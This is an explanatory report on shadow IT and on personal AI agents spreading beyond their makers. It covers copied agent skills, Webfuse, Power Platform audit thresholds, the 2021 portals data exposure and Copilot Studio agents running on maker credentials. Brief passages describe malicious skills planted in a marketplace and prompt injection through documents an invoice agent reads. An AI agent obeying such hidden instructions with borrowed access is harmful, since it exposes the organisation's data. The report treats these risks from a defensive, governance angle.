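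Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, matched 2,462 skills in software projects to the published skills they came from. About three-quarters of the copies were nearly identical to the published version when developers adopted them, and developers never changed 53% of the copies afterwards. The originals of 40.2% of those unchanged copies had since been updated. Of the copies that developers did edit, 689 had originals that also changed, and 429 of those copies diverged from the original instead of incorporating its changes.

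Together, these figures mean that about 1,210 originals changed after somebody copied them, and only about 260 of the copies, or 21%, matched the new version. Seddik (2026) found nearly the same rate in *Skill Constellations*, which used the dated history of skill files on GitHub to reconstruct who copied what from whom. Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. When a group of projects held identical copies and some of them changed, the same change reached every copy only 11.1% of the time. Seddik's method often identifies a large catalogue of skills as the source instead of the original author.

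Not every missed edit matters. According to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), many changes to skills refine or complete the instructions, and work on security and verification remains underdeveloped. But a missed correction can be more serious in a skill than in a written guide, because a person may notice that a guide is out of date, while an agent may follow the old instruction. Skills can also run commands with the user's permissions. Zhu and colleagues mention a January 2026 incident that added more than 1,200 malicious skills to OpenClaw, which has a public skill marketplace.

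If the purchaser's colleagues had copied her invoice agent and adopted her corrections as rarely as these developers did, nine or ten of twelve copies would still enter credit notes as charges after she fixed the fault. People in one office may adopt more of her corrections, since she can tell them about each one. Seddik found that the odds of a change reaching every copy were 3.3 times as high when a single owner held them all. But the purchaser first has to know who has a copy, and developers who adapt a skill often delete the licence and the author's name. Gao and colleagues found that developers frequently removed nothing else.

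### Checking the sources that people copy from

A reviewer who cannot follow every copy could start with the people whose skills others tend to copy. Seddik ranked GitHub repositories using only data from before April 2026, mainly by how often others had already copied from them, and then checked the ranking against later adoptions. Removing the risky skills from the 100 highest-ranked repositories would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of such skills. Doing the same for the 100 repositories with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, would have prevented only 0.5%. A skill counted as risky if it could do things such as run programs, even if nobody had written it to cause harm.

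Even a list drawn up with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of the adoptions, because roughly half involved skills that did not yet exist at the time of the review. Reviewers would therefore have to repeat the review, but they would usually have a few weeks to act on a new skill, since it reached few of its eventual adopters in the first week. Reading a skill would not take long, as the median length of the 138,133 skills examined in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) is 687 words.

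Seddik recommends that platforms distribute a reference to a particular version of a skill instead of a loose copy. On CoScripter's wiki, everyone ran the latest text, so the correction to the Facebook script reached users immediately, but the accidental deletion of a colleague's script would have too. With numbered versions, users could keep the one that works, see that a newer one exists and decide whether to switch.

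## A university system built outside the IT department

IBM's researchers built CoScripter hoping that employees would share their scripts. Many workplace tools spread without such a plan, and managers find out later. Researchers call these tools shadow IT when staff use them without the IT department's approval or knowledge. The 2026 surveys of unapproved AI mostly counted users, but older research on shadow IT also covers why staff built particular systems, who came to depend on them and how managers responded.

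One of the fullest accounts is of Webfuse, a web system for teaching at Central Queensland University in Australia. For *Shadow Systems*, Behrens (2009) interviewed 17 people there, including users, developers, IT staff and senior managers, and read emails and policies. She worked at the university and had written papers with David Jones, the academic who designed Webfuse. Most of the figures on its use come from Jones, so the account is probably favourable to Webfuse.

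### The gap that Webfuse filled

Jones designed the system in 1996, and staff began using it for course websites the next year. One of the university's five faculties paid for and controlled it. In 2001 the university moved its student and financial administration to PeopleSoft, an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which is a single set of programs meant to handle most of an organisation's administration.

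Behrens and Sedera (2004), in *Why Do Shadow Systems Exist after an ERP Implementation?*, interviewed 11 users, sponsors and developers of the unofficial systems used alongside PeopleSoft. They concluded that staff built such systems when the "gap" between what they needed and what the official software provided was wide enough. What staff built depended on the money, skills and support they had.

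Getting a class list out of PeopleSoft took 26 steps in two applications. A member of the IT division said a requested change could take six months or a year, or never happen. The division was slow partly because the Queensland government had issued a qualified audit at the end of 2001, meaning it had reservations about the university's accounts, and fixing that took priority throughout 2002. Developers also had to reapply any custom change to PeopleSoft after each upgrade.

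Webfuse's developers could respond much faster. Staff had to upload final results to PeopleSoft and then read a report line by line to find any that had failed to load. A course could have 2,000 results. An administrator mentioned the problem to a Webfuse developer, who added an upload function. An academic told Behrens that she now needed two clicks and looked only at the errors Webfuse listed. This saved her a lot of time, but she would probably no longer notice an error that Webfuse failed to list.

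### How use spread beyond the faculty

In early 1999 only five of 60 academics made significant use of Webfuse, and its designer, Jones, made half of all the edits, according to *The life and death of Webfuse* (Jones, 2012). The developers then changed the system and how they supported it. They worked inside the faculty and used what they saw there to decide what to build next, according to *An Information Systems Design Theory for e-Learning* (Jones and Gregor, 2004). Between 1999 and 2002 the faculty's student numbers doubled, mainly because of overseas students, and the developers added tools for submitting assignments, generating timetables and reviewing grades.

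By 2003 other faculties were negotiating for access to Webfuse, and by 2009 more than 12,000 students and 1,100 staff across the university were using its services. Jones calculated adoption rates above 100% for some features, because staff whose courses ran on Blackboard, the university's official teaching system, also used Webfuse's email and assignment tools. A rate above 100% is a clear sign that a tool has outgrown its intended audience, but an employer can calculate it only if someone recorded the size of that audience.

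Two parts of Webfuse began as personal tools. Jones created the course barometer only for his own courses. It was a form on which students could comment anonymously while a course was still running. From 2001 to 2005 every Webfuse course site had to include one, and in 2007 and 2008 the barometer was part of a university-wide effort to encourage feedback, which also covered Blackboard courses. In 2006 Jones made a tool for collecting and marking his students' blogs, and more than 2,050 students in 26 course offerings eventually used it. Jones doesn't mention any new review of either tool as more people began to use it.

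### What managers did when they noticed

Senior managers learned how much staff depended on Webfuse when they ordered an immediate partial shutdown in August 2003, after hearing that it was showing inaccurate information. The support team complied, although many staff needed the affected parts for the daily running of their courses. The information was accurate, and the person who had passed on the complaint had misunderstood, but this emerged only after senior academics protested. The managers then reversed their decision.

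Their main concern about unofficial systems in general was the "hit by a bus" scenario, in which the only person who understands a system is suddenly gone. Behrens found that Webfuse was largely protected against this. The team kept its documentation as complete as possible and made sure that essential knowledge was never held by just one person. Its members also had formal job descriptions from the human resources department. Most people who make personal AI agents build them alone and are unlikely to have any of these safeguards.

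IT staff and managers also objected that Webfuse was outside the structure that controlled IT work, and they often called it a "feral system". But one IT manager admitted that it would probably have been less successful under the IT division's control. The division worked to predetermined goals, and a system like Webfuse was not among its priorities when academics needed one.

The objection did not apply equally to every unofficial system. The IT division had its own, a reporting tool called Impromptu, which also made up for PeopleSoft's shortcomings. Behrens and Sedera's interviewees considered Impromptu legitimate only because it belonged to the IT division. A member of the division acknowledged that nobody asked his colleagues to explain why they needed it, the way people asked about the faculty's system.

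In 2005 or 2006 the university transferred Webfuse to the IT division. Interviewees believed this happened because a hostile senior manager had replaced a supportive one. By the time Behrens wrote, the division had moved members of the support team to other projects, and many people doubted that Webfuse would survive. The university adopted another teaching system, Moodle, in 2010, but staff were still using a few of Webfuse's services in 2012.

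### What happens to unofficial systems after discovery

The IT division took over Webfuse, and an official system later replaced it. In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020) collected the histories of 27 unofficial systems at 17 organisations based in Germany and Switzerland to find out how common such outcomes are. They conducted 35 interviews, mostly in 2015 and 2016, with people who had built, used, sponsored or overseen the systems.

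The researchers recorded whether each system had technical problems, such as outdated software, and whether it had social ones, such as dependence on a single person. They also noted four conditions: how widely people used the system, how important its task was, how strict the organisation's IT rules were, and whether the business unit and the IT department trusted each other. They then looked for combinations shared by at least two systems with the same outcome. The table shows these combinations, which cover 22 of the 27 systems.

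| Outcome | Systems | Conditions in the shared combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down without a replacement | 4 | Technical and social problems, few users, unimportant task, relaxed rules, little trust |
| Replaced by another system | 11 | Technical and social problems, few users, necessary task; trust in some cases, not in others |
| Kept and taken over by the IT department | 4 | Neither kind of problem, many users, important task, strict rules, little trust |
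| Kept by the business unit | 8 | Neither kind of problem, important task, relaxed rules, little trust; many or few users |

An employee at an IT services company had built a Microsoft Access database to plan the company's IT, but its data was badly structured and only he could maintain it, which contributed to serious planning mistakes or near misses. The company replaced the database and involved him in the work, so he was willing to contribute what he knew. A mid-sized bank instead kept a system that delivered market data to many of its units. The system worked well, but the bank transferred it to the IT department because of its strict rules against decentralised software.

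Organisations discontinued two of the eight widely used systems and, by subtraction, 13 of the 19 with narrower use. Twenty-seven systems are too few for reliable percentages, and some may have gained more users because they were better. Still, the difference fits what Fürstenau and colleagues expected, since more people and other systems depend on a widely used system. An employer that waits until a tool is popular before reviewing it may therefore find that it can no longer realistically shut it down.

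According to the same researchers, organisations often discover unofficial systems during a reorganisation or a major change of IT systems, or when a fault disrupts work and the IT department has to help. None of these events depends directly on how many people use a system, so a system could gain hundreds of users without the IT department knowing.

### Rating the systems in one department

Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden (2014) developed a method for finding unofficial systems without waiting for such an event, described in *Managing Shadow IT Instances*. They tried it on one process or department at each of three companies: benefits statements at a Swiss insurer, order management at a German engineering company, and corporate marketing at a German electronics manufacturer. They began with process manuals, software inventories and helpdesk reports, then asked business staff to describe all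 the software they used for the process. They found 6 unofficial tools at the insurer, 52 at the engineering company and 41 at the manufacturer.

The researchers and company staff then rated each tool from 0 to 10 on several points, with weights that each company chose. They combined the ratings into two main scores:

- **Relevance and criticality:** the tool's strategic importance, and how critical it was for business processes, IT security, legal compliance and official IT services.
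- **Quality:** the state of the tool itself, how its makers had developed it, the support available, the quality of its information and how well it handled the process.

A chart of the two scores served as a guide to what to do with each tool. The companies tended to rebuild or replace important tools of low quality, or to integrate them into official software. For important tools of good quality, the IT department took over routine tasks, such as looking after hardware, while the business unit kept those that needed its own knowledge, such as specialised calculations. The companies only registered and monitored less important tools of reasonable quality. The engineering company decided to rebuild a product database that a business department had been running on its own web server.

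Zimmermann and colleagues also recorded each tool's size, including its number of users. They showed size on the chart but not as one of the two main scores, so a tool that went from one user to 13 would stay in the same place unless somebody also raised another rating. Even then the change could be small. Suppose a company took a simple average of the five parts of relevance and criticality. If the finance department began to depend on the purchaser's invoice agent and the agent's rating for business processes rose from 3 to 8, the average would rise by only one point.

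The researchers acknowledged that the ratings were subjective, and they had taken part in the discussions themselves. Company staff found the method easy to apply but regarded the results as a snapshot. A rating can therefore go out of date, just as an approval can, although the next reviewer can at least use a register to see where to look.

Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden developed the division of tasks further with four organisations in *Governing Identified Shadow IT by Allocating IT Task Responsibilities* (2016). In 2017, they reported in *A multiple case study on the nature and management of shadow information technology* that companies had chosen to rebuild the system or give some of its tasks to the IT department in 62% of cases.

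### A risk and a sign of unmet needs

IT departments have good reasons to worry about unofficial systems. In the cases that Fürstenau and colleagues collected, one company depended on outside consultants, the only people who understood its system for pricing reinsurance. Another, a recycling firm, installed an unofficial route-planning system in its trucks, but the software company it had hired went bankrupt. Behrens's interviews are weaker evidence on security, because she asked people about their experiences and did not test Webfuse for errors or unauthorised access. Users' enthusiasm shows that a tool is useful, but users may not be able to tell whether it is safe.

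*The Rise and Fall of a Shadow System* (Jones, Behrens and colleagues, 2004) concluded from an eight-year case that unofficial systems can also be useful signs of problems with official ones. *Power Relationships that Lead to the Development of Feral Systems* (Kerr, Houghton and Burgess, 2007) found that similar problems led to unofficial systems at a large transport utility, where staff distrusted the new ERP system, had been poorly trained and struggled to get data out of it.

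An unsafe tool may still meet a real need, and the practical disagreement is over what should happen to that need when managers remove the tool. *Shadow Systems, Risk, and Shifting Power Relations in Organizations* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2017) describes a cycle in which business units under cost and time pressure turn to unofficial systems, which managers later shut down or centralise because of the risk. Its findings suggest that the cycle may continue if managers don't address the original causes. For instance, if an employer bans the purchaser's shared invoice agent, her colleagues still have invoices to enter, and each may set up a private agent that is harder to find.

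### Systems that nobody found

All of these studies cover systems that people were willing to show researchers. Behrens chose Webfuse partly because it was popular at her own university, which gave her access to a system that people might otherwise hide. Fürstenau and colleagues asked for cases that interviewees considered critical or revealing, and did not think a systematic search was feasible.

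How an IT department learns about unofficial systems can greatly distort its estimate of how many are faulty. Suppose 20 of an organisation's 100 unofficial systems have serious faults, and the IT department hears about 60% of those but only 10% of the others. It then knows about 12 faulty systems and 8 sound ones, so the share with serious faults appears to be 60%, three times the true share. The department could also underestimate the share if staff hide the tools they are most worried about or if failed tools disappear before anyone asks about them.

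The two main studies may also have different results partly because they found systems in different ways. Organisations discontinued 15 of the 27 systems in the interviews about memorable cases, while the search of three companies found no tool that the companies thought they should simply abandon. Some of this difference comes from definitions, since replacement counted as a form of renovation in the search. But a search that lists everything in a department will also include small spreadsheets and devices that nobody would think worth mentioning to a researcher.

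Even that search could miss tools that staff did not mention. The three totals also can't be used to estimate a rate for a whole company, because each covers a different kind of work. An employer could get a better estimate by searching randomly chosen departments, using the same method in each, after promising staff that nobody will lose a useful tool just for reporting it.

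## Microsoft Power Platform and its audience thresholds

Microsoft Power Platform is a no-code and low-code platform, which lets people who are not programmers assemble software from ready-made parts. They use Power Apps to make small business apps, Power Automate to make flows (sequences of steps that run automatically), and Copilot Studio to make chatbots and AI agents. Staff build these tools inside the employer's own Microsoft account, where administrators can see them, so an employer searching for unofficial tools can get much of the list from the software instead of depending on staff to mention them.

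In slides presented in April, Microsoft's IT department counted 557,000 Power Apps within the company, almost two for each of its roughly 305,000 employees and vendor staff (Microsoft, 2026). Nobody could review them all closely, so an employer needs some way to choose which ones get a close review.

One possible sign is a growing audience. Two employees at H&M, the Swedish clothing retailer, made an app that shows colleagues where each of them is working that day. They first released it to their own team, but word spread through the company's online community and more than 1,000 employees were soon using it, according to Microsoft's *H&M Group strikes an effective balance of Power Platform development and security* (2021). The growth seems to have done no harm, and H&M's IT security group validated the app's handling of personal data. But the company found that some heavily used apps had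 a single owner, with nobody to maintain them if that person left.

H&M made this discovery with the Power Platform Center of Excellence (CoE) Starter Kit, a set of Microsoft templates for the team that oversees Power Platform in an organisation. The kit includes a working rule that triggers another review of a tool based on the size of its audience.

### When the maker has to explain an app

The kit runs a scheduled flow that checks every app in the organisation. According to Microsoft's *Use governance components*, it emails the maker of any app that has no business justification and is shared with more than 20 users or at least one group. For a chatbot, the trigger is more than 50 launches. Administrators can change these numbers.

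Microsoft's *Set up Developer Compliance components* gives another default for apps, 30 launches in the last 30 days. It also gives the user threshold as 20 or more instead of more than 20, so an employer should settle which figure applies before telling staff about the rule.

Microsoft's *App auditing process* illustrates the purpose with a fictional company, Contoso. Contoso's IT department can see how many people have access to each app, but it doesn't know what the apps are for or how to help when a user calls the helpdesk. There are too many makers to contact one by one, so the kit collects the answers. The rule was therefore mainly a way to organise support. In the FAQ for its *CoE Starter Kit*, Microsoft cautions that a process in the kit "isn't a security feature".

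The email links to a form in which the maker has to explain:

- the business need that the app meets
- how the app affects the work of the people who use it
- who has access, and how that changes when people join, move or leave
- which other services or data connections the app needs in order to work

If she rates the app's impact as high, she must also upload a plan for what its users would do during an outage. The kit separately prompts her to add a short description of the app, and to republish it if she last published it more than 60 days ago, so that it runs on a recent version of Power Apps.

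These questions resemble those that Grossman and Ozluk wanted researchers to ask people who build spreadsheets, and cover much of what a personal-use approval leaves out.

Once the maker has answered, an administrator can examine the app, record a risk assessment and decide whether to list it in a company-wide catalogue. The review can therefore enlarge the app's audience. That is reasonable for a good app, but the administrator is then approving it for people the maker may not have considered when she filled in the form.

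### Quarantine after seven days

If the maker does not submit the details within seven days, a daily flow can quarantine the app. Anyone who opens it then sees a message saying they cannot use it, and the maker gets an email explaining what to do. The flow does not quarantine an app if an administrator has already completed its risk assessment.

Microsoft gives two accounts of how quarantine ends. In one, the kit releases the app automatically when the maker submits the form. In the other, an administrator has to assess the risk, mark the assessment as complete and release the app by hand. Under the first account, a maker could end the quarantine with a form that nobody has read. Microsoft's release notes for the kit list a bug in which the compliance app handled the status of risk assessments differently for apps, chatbots and flows. An employer that relies on the rule would need to test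 which account applies to its own installation.

Quarantine can also interrupt useful work. If the purchaser in the invoice example had built a Power App and gone on leave for two weeks, the deadline would pass before she saw the email, and her colleagues would lose the app halfway through her absence. A quarantine disrupts more work when more people depend on the app, but the rule sets the same seven-day deadline for an app with 25 occasional users as for one that a whole department needs every morning.

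Probably for this reason, the kit does not quarantine anything when first installed. Power Platform divides apps and data into separate spaces called environments, and administrators have to include each one in quarantine by hand, according to Microsoft's *Set up app quarantine components*. Quarantine also works only for canvas apps, whose makers lay out the screens themselves. The kit can request a justification for a chatbot, but this flow cannot stop the chatbot if nobody answers.

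### Apps whose maker has left

The kit also looks for orphaned tools, whose owners have left the company. It messages the former owner's manager, who can take over the apps and flows, reassign them or delete them, all at once or one at a time. If the kit cannot identify a manager, it sends the list to the administrators.

This process gives each tool an owner, but not necessarily one who understands it. The manager may never have opened the app and can quickly clear the message by choosing "take ownership of them all". The new owner may struggle with the app, as Robeco's analysts did with inherited spreadsheets.

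The kit sends owners a request to delete tools that seem to have fallen out of use. It treats an app as inactive if nobody has changed or launched it for six months. For a flow, it checks only for changes, so one that has worked well for six months without any can look abandoned, however many people rely on its results. The risk is limited because the kit deletes a tool only if the owner agrees, and then only after three weeks. If she ignores the request, the tool stays and her manager is notified.

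### What the thresholds count

The sharing threshold counts the people who can open an app, whether or not they do. It can also miss a large increase in risk. Suppose the purchaser shared her invoice tool with 19 colleagues who ran it as often, and checked it as loosely, as those in the earlier example. Unnoticed errors would rise 96-fold, from 0.04 to 3.84 a week, without putting her above the threshold. Sharing the tool with a group of three would put her above it.

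Launches are a better measure of use, but a poor guide to how many people use an app. If the purchaser worked alone and ran the app 20 times a week, that would be about 86 launches in 30 days, nearly three times the default threshold. The table applies both thresholds to some invented cases.

| Situation | Sharing threshold | 30 launches in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The maker alone, 86 launches | Not reached | Reached |
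| Shared by name with 19 colleagues, 25 launches in all | Not reached | Not reached |
| Shared with a group of three, 10 launches in all | Reached | Not reached |
| Thirty colleagues with a copy each, 5 launches per copy | Not reached | Not reached |
| The maker alone, 5 launches, and finance relies on the results | Not reached | Not reached |

Neither threshold detects copying or dependence, and no count of users per tool would. The chatbot threshold is also weak because its 50 launches have no time limit. The purchaser would pass it by herself in her third week, but 45 colleagues who each tried a chatbot once would not.

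Makers also have to justify an app only once. The flow checks for widely shared apps that have no justification, so a maker who explained her app when it had 21 users will not have to explain it again when it has 1,000. Later emails concern a missing description, an old version or a missing outage plan. Whether an outage plan is needed depends on the impact the maker herself reported, which may have been low at the time.

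Under these defaults, H&M's location app would have prompted only one request, early in its growth. An employer could instead record the number of users at each review and ask again whenever that number doubles. An app that grew from 21 users to 1,000 would then prompt five further requests, at 42, 84, 168, 336 and 672 users.

### How the rule performed

There seem to be no published figures on how many makers answered the emails, how many apps organisations quarantined or how often a review led to a change. But Microsoft says makers sometimes ignore the requests about inactive apps, so the kit sends their managers a list of unanswered requests.

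Microsoft's *Arm enables low-code adoption with a thriving Power Platform Center of Excellence* is the fullest account from a user of the kit. Arm, a British chip designer with about 8,500 employees, installed the kit and found tens of environments, hundreds of apps and thousands of flows. Garry Pope and Bill Young, who ran the platform there, used only the core part of the kit, which collects the data. They chose to contact makers individually rather than send them "a stern compliance email".

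A year after Arm installed the kit, it had 66% fewer environments and 80% fewer apps, but 22% more makers. Pope said that some makers had forgotten what they had built until he called, and then started building again. He said he would have lost them if he had sent them all a standard email and deleted the apps.

This is fair evidence that a conversation produces information that a form might not. However, Arm was mostly looking for unused tools. It chose them with a score based on when someone had last launched or changed an app and whether its name contained words such as "test". The 80% fall therefore shows how many apps were clutter, but not whether Arm noticed an app that had outgrown its purpose. Microsoft also published the account to promote the product.

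A ten-minute conversation about each of Microsoft's 557,000 apps would take about 93,000 hours in total, so an employer of that size needs a threshold to decide whom to call, even if it prefers Arm's method.

### The kit's retirement and what replaces the rule

Microsoft no longer actively maintains the kit. It will not add features and no longer reviews reported faults, except for security vulnerabilities. Organisations can still install the kit, and existing installations will keep running until something breaks. According to Hexaware's *The CoE Starter Kit Is Retiring* (2026), the last major update came out in February 2026 and Microsoft confirmed the end of active maintenance in May.

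Microsoft directs customers to four parts of the standard Power Platform admin center. Inventory lists the organisation's apps, flows and agents. Usage shows the most used ones and their owners, Monitor tracks whether heavily used ones are working properly, and Actions recommends steps to reduce risks. Microsoft doesn't describe any of these as automatically sending a request to a maker whose app has passed an audience threshold. Administrators can find popular apps and write to their owners, but they have to check for those apps on their own initiative.

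Hexaware, an IT services company with an interest in pointing out gaps, reports that administrators still have to connect the inventory with ownership, usage and compliance by hand or with other software. It also notes that the admin center keeps usage data for only a short time. This makes growth harder to detect, because an administrator who sees 300 users today needs an older figure to know whether the app had 290 or 3 when somebody approved it.

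Microsoft also offers Managed Environments, a paid-for or separately enabled set of controls in the admin center that can limit sharing in advance, including for agents. The kit has never limited sharing and offers only "a reactive way to identify highly shared resources", according to Microsoft's *Power Platform Center of Excellence (CoE) Starter Kit overview*.

Microsoft's own IT department is stricter. Its employees start in personal, single-owner environments that don't allow sharing, according to the Microsoft slides. A maker who wants other users has to request a different environment, which requires compliance reviews and periodic confirmation that it is still needed. Review therefore begins with the first colleague instead of the twenty-first. This catches sharing early, but it doesn't detect copying or dependence.

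The closest successor to the old rule for agents is the Compliance Hub, described in Microsoft's *Set up and configure Copilot Studio Kit Compliance Hub*. A daily scan compares each agent's settings with thresholds the employer chooses. If an agent crosses one, the hub opens a case, and the maker must state the agent's purpose, how sensitive its data is and how many users she expects. By default, an overdue low-risk case goes to an administrator after 10 days, while the hub disables a medium-risk agent after 5 days and deletes a high-risk one after 3. The owner of a disabled agent can still edit it and then ask an administrator to restore it.

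By default, an administrator must approve each notice before the hub sends it or starts the deadline. Microsoft recommends keeping this approval step at first, so that a badly chosen threshold does not flood makers with notices or cause their agents to be deleted.

Microsoft's examples of violations concern settings, such as letting anyone use an agent without logging in, and not audience size. The expected number of users is the maker's forecast, and Scaffidi and colleagues' results on web scripts suggest that such forecasts will often be wrong. Microsoft describes no later step that compares the forecast with the actual number.

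### The 2021 exposure of Power Apps portals

Thresholds based on sharing also assume that the employer knows who can open a tool. In 2021 many organisations were wrong about this. Power Apps portals were public websites that staff could build using their organisation's data, for example to let people book vaccinations. A portal might rightly show everyone the clinic locations while keeping patients' names private.

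Makers displayed data through lists, which drew their contents from tables. They could set permissions on a table to control who saw which records, and switch on a feed that let other software fetch a list's contents directly. But a list ignored the table's permissions unless the maker turned on a further setting for that list, which Microsoft had left off by default. A maker who restricted the table and switched on the feed, but missed that setting, made the data available to anyone on the internet.

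An analyst at UpGuard, a cybersecurity company, found the first such portal on May 24, 2021. UpGuard then searched for others and found more than a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals, though not all of them contained sensitive data. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) reports that the company notified 47 organisations, whose portals had exposed 38 million records in total.

The organisations included American Airlines, Ford, New York City's schools and the state health departments of Maryland and Indiana. At the transport company J.B. Hunt, more than 250,000 records contained what appeared to be US Social Security numbers. Microsoft also exposed data, including 332,000 records from a portal for payroll questions.

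Fewer than 38 million people were affected, because the same person could appear in several lists. In Indiana's main portal, two lists held about 1.09 million records on 749,618 people.

UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on June 24. Five days later Microsoft closed the case, having decided that the behaviour was "by design", and UpGuard began to contact the organisations itself. Microsoft's documentation warned that a feed would be public without the right settings, but several government bodies told UpGuard that security reviews of their apps had missed the problem. Like JPMorgan's model reviewers, they had a formal process, but these reviewers did not know what to look for.

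The makers were mistaken about who could read the data, which is a different problem from a tool having many users. Indiana's access logs showed that only UpGuard had downloaded its records. A maker could not easily have checked this herself, because organisations had to ask Microsoft for the logs. Counting the people and groups with access would not have helped either, because the count would have left out anonymous visitors.

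Forrester's *Our Take On The Microsoft Power Apps Portals Data Leak* argues that IT teams, rather than office staff, built most or all of the portals that exposed data. Its reasons are that many companies do not let other employees create public portals, the projects were large, and few people without technical training would use a data feed. The argument is persuasive, though it is an inference and not a count. It also makes the default setting look more dangerous, because amateurs would have been even less likely than IT staff to notice it. Microsoft told Jercich that only a small subset of customers had configured their portals this way (*Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*).

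Microsoft later released a tool that checks portals for open lists. It also now enforces table permissions on every list in newly created sites, whatever the list's own setting, so a maker who wants anonymous visitors to see the data has to grant them access explicitly. The change also covers trial sites that an organisation converts to full ones. An organisation with an older portal still has reason to check its lists.

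## Copilot Studio agents that use their maker's access

In 2021, some organisations exposed data through Power Apps portals because they had misjudged who could open a list. With a Copilot Studio agent, an employer has to know both who can open it and whose login it then uses. If it uses its maker's login, an employee with no access to a database may still be able to get its contents through the agent.

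A maker usually connects her agent to other systems, such as a database, a mailbox or a file store, and can choose between two settings for each connection. With end-user credentials, everyone who runs the agent signs in to the other system with their own account. With maker credentials, the agent uses the maker's login no matter who runs it.

While the maker is the only user, both settings give the same result, because she signs in as herself either way. The results can differ once she adds a colleague. A manager who watched her demonstrate the agent and approved it for personal use could not have told which setting she had chosen.

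### One request, with two different logins

The purchaser in the invoice example might connect her agent to a database of supplier contracts, so that it can compare invoices with agreed prices. She may read the database, but a junior colleague who helps with data entry may not. If she chose maker credentials and then shared the agent with him, his question about one supplier's discount would go through four steps:

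1. Copilot Studio confirms that he has signed in with his work account and that the purchaser has given him access to the agent.
2. The agent's language model selects the contracts database as the place to look and prepares a query.
3. The agent sends the query through the connection that the purchaser set up. The database checks her permissions, which are sufficient, and returns the contract.
4. The model writes an answer from the contract, and the colleague learns the discount.

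Both access checks worked correctly. The first confirmed that he may use the agent, and the second that the purchaser may read the contract, but nothing checked whether he may read it. If the database keeps a log, it will probably record the purchaser's account, so an auditor could conclude that she had looked up the discount herself.

With end-user credentials, the third step of the request is different. According to Microsoft, the agent asks the user to sign in to the connected service if he hasn't already, then acts under his identity. The database would check the junior colleague's permissions and deny access, so the agent could not tell him the discount.

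The consequences can be worse if the agent can change records. Microsoft warns that maker credentials weaken separation of duties, the principle that one person should not control every part of a sensitive transaction. Suppose a manager builds an agent that uses her login to approve routine orders. If she shares it with the staff who place orders, one of them could use it to approve his own. The earlier formula for unnoticed errors would not count this, because the agent would have made no mistake.

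### Why makers choose their own login

Some makers want this behaviour. On Microsoft's support forum, Duffy (2026) described an agent that was supposed to give its users data from ServiceNow, a system companies use to manage IT requests. Duffy had read-only access and thought that was enough for everyone. A coworker who had already had the same problem told Duffy the solution, which was to switch the tool to maker credentials.

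When an agent uses end-user credentials, a colleague without an account in the connected system gets an error and complains to the maker, who may switch the agent to her own login. The agent then works for everyone, so nobody has a reason to report a problem. Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* says that sharing agents with connections to outside systems "can be challenging" because each connection belongs to an individual user, so an agent may work for its maker and nobody else.

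Maker credentials are sometimes the sensible choice. Microsoft recommends them for low-risk lookups, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postal code, and recommends end-user credentials when only certain people may see the data. If colleagues only need delivery dates, a tool that looks up one date through the purchaser's login also exposes less data than giving them accounts in the contracts database. But if the language model can write its own queries, colleagues may be able to get anything the purchaser can read. An approver therefore needs to know what the tool can do as well as whose login it uses.

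Sources disagree about whose login an agent's tools use by default. Microsoft says end-user credentials are the default for connectors and flows, but its list of common misconfigurations describes the maker's login as the default for "certain tools". In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust calls the maker's login the default for a tool's connection. The default may depend on the kind of tool. An employer would do better to check its existing agents than to rely on these descriptions.

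The same researcher warns about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read. An invoice agent reads documents from outside the company all day. If the agent uses maker credentials, a successful attack could use the purchaser's access even when the most junior colleague is running it.

### The help-desk agent that nobody reviewed

In February 2026 Microsoft published ten common agent misconfigurations that it had observed in customers' organisations. Five of them bear directly on agents that outgrow their first user:

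- **Broad sharing:** makers give the whole organisation or large groups access because it is quick and easy, and people who don't know the agent's purpose may set off sensitive actions.
- **Maker credentials:** makers turn them on for convenience during testing, and the setting remains after publication.
- **Copied tool connections:** makers copy connections between agents, or leave them active after the original need has passed. These connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside tools and data.
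- **Dormant agents:** a published agent that nobody uses can still respond, and any action that runs on its maker's login may still work.
- **Orphaned agents:** these may keep running and reading data with nobody responsible for them.

The other five are risky web requests, emails that could carry data out of the company, passwords written into the agent, agents that require no login, and agents without instructions.

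Microsoft's post opens with an invented example in which a support team member builds a help-desk agent and uses an MCP tool to connect it to a company database, so that it can give better answers. He decides on his own not to require users to log in, reasoning that he has shared the agent only internally and the data belongs to employees anyway. The agent goes live without an alert or a review. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten misconfigurations in this agent and says that agents like it are surprisingly common.

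The maker dropped the login because of the audience he had in mind. But anyone with the link can use an agent that has no login, and he cannot control who forwards the link. Any approval he gave rested on his guess about who would use the agent.

Copied connections are a problem even when an agent has only one user. If the purchaser saves time by reusing a connection from a colleague's agent, her agent may also gain a tool for deleting records that nobody considered when approving it. The developers who copied agent skills on GitHub often missed later corrections, and a maker who copies a connection could similarly miss a decision to withdraw it.

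A review that starts only when use grows can miss dormant agents. An agent that nobody has used for a month would come last on a list ranked by number of users, although its access to data might not have changed. Microsoft's search for published dormant agents uses a cut-off of 30 days without use.

### What happens when the maker leaves

In August 2025 Microsoft announced controls that let administrators find orphaned agents, whose makers have left, and review, block or delete them. Administrators can also assign a new owner to a shared agent. Microsoft's *Power Platform inventory* recommends looking up an employee's agents before the employee leaves, whereas the Center of Excellence kit acts only after the owner has left.

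Since August 2026, an agent made in Agent Builder, a simpler tool within Microsoft 365 Copilot, can have several owners, according to Topedia's *Copilot Agent Builder supports multiple agent owners and a redesigned sharing experience*. Adding a second owner is a better safeguard than reassigning the agent later, because the second owner can learn how it works before the first one leaves.

Newer Copilot Studio agents also have an identity in Microsoft's login system, with a named sponsor who is accountable for the agent's purpose. Simform, a software company, found that the sponsor is by default the person who made the agent. An employer can change the sponsor later, but Simform found no documented setting for choosing someone else from the start. An employee who built an agent for her own work can therefore remain accountable for it after it becomes widely used.

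Giving an agent a new owner doesn't necessarily solve the credentials problem. The new owner has to find out which of the agent's connections still use the former maker's login, and whether colleagues should have that access.

### How many shared agents use maker credentials

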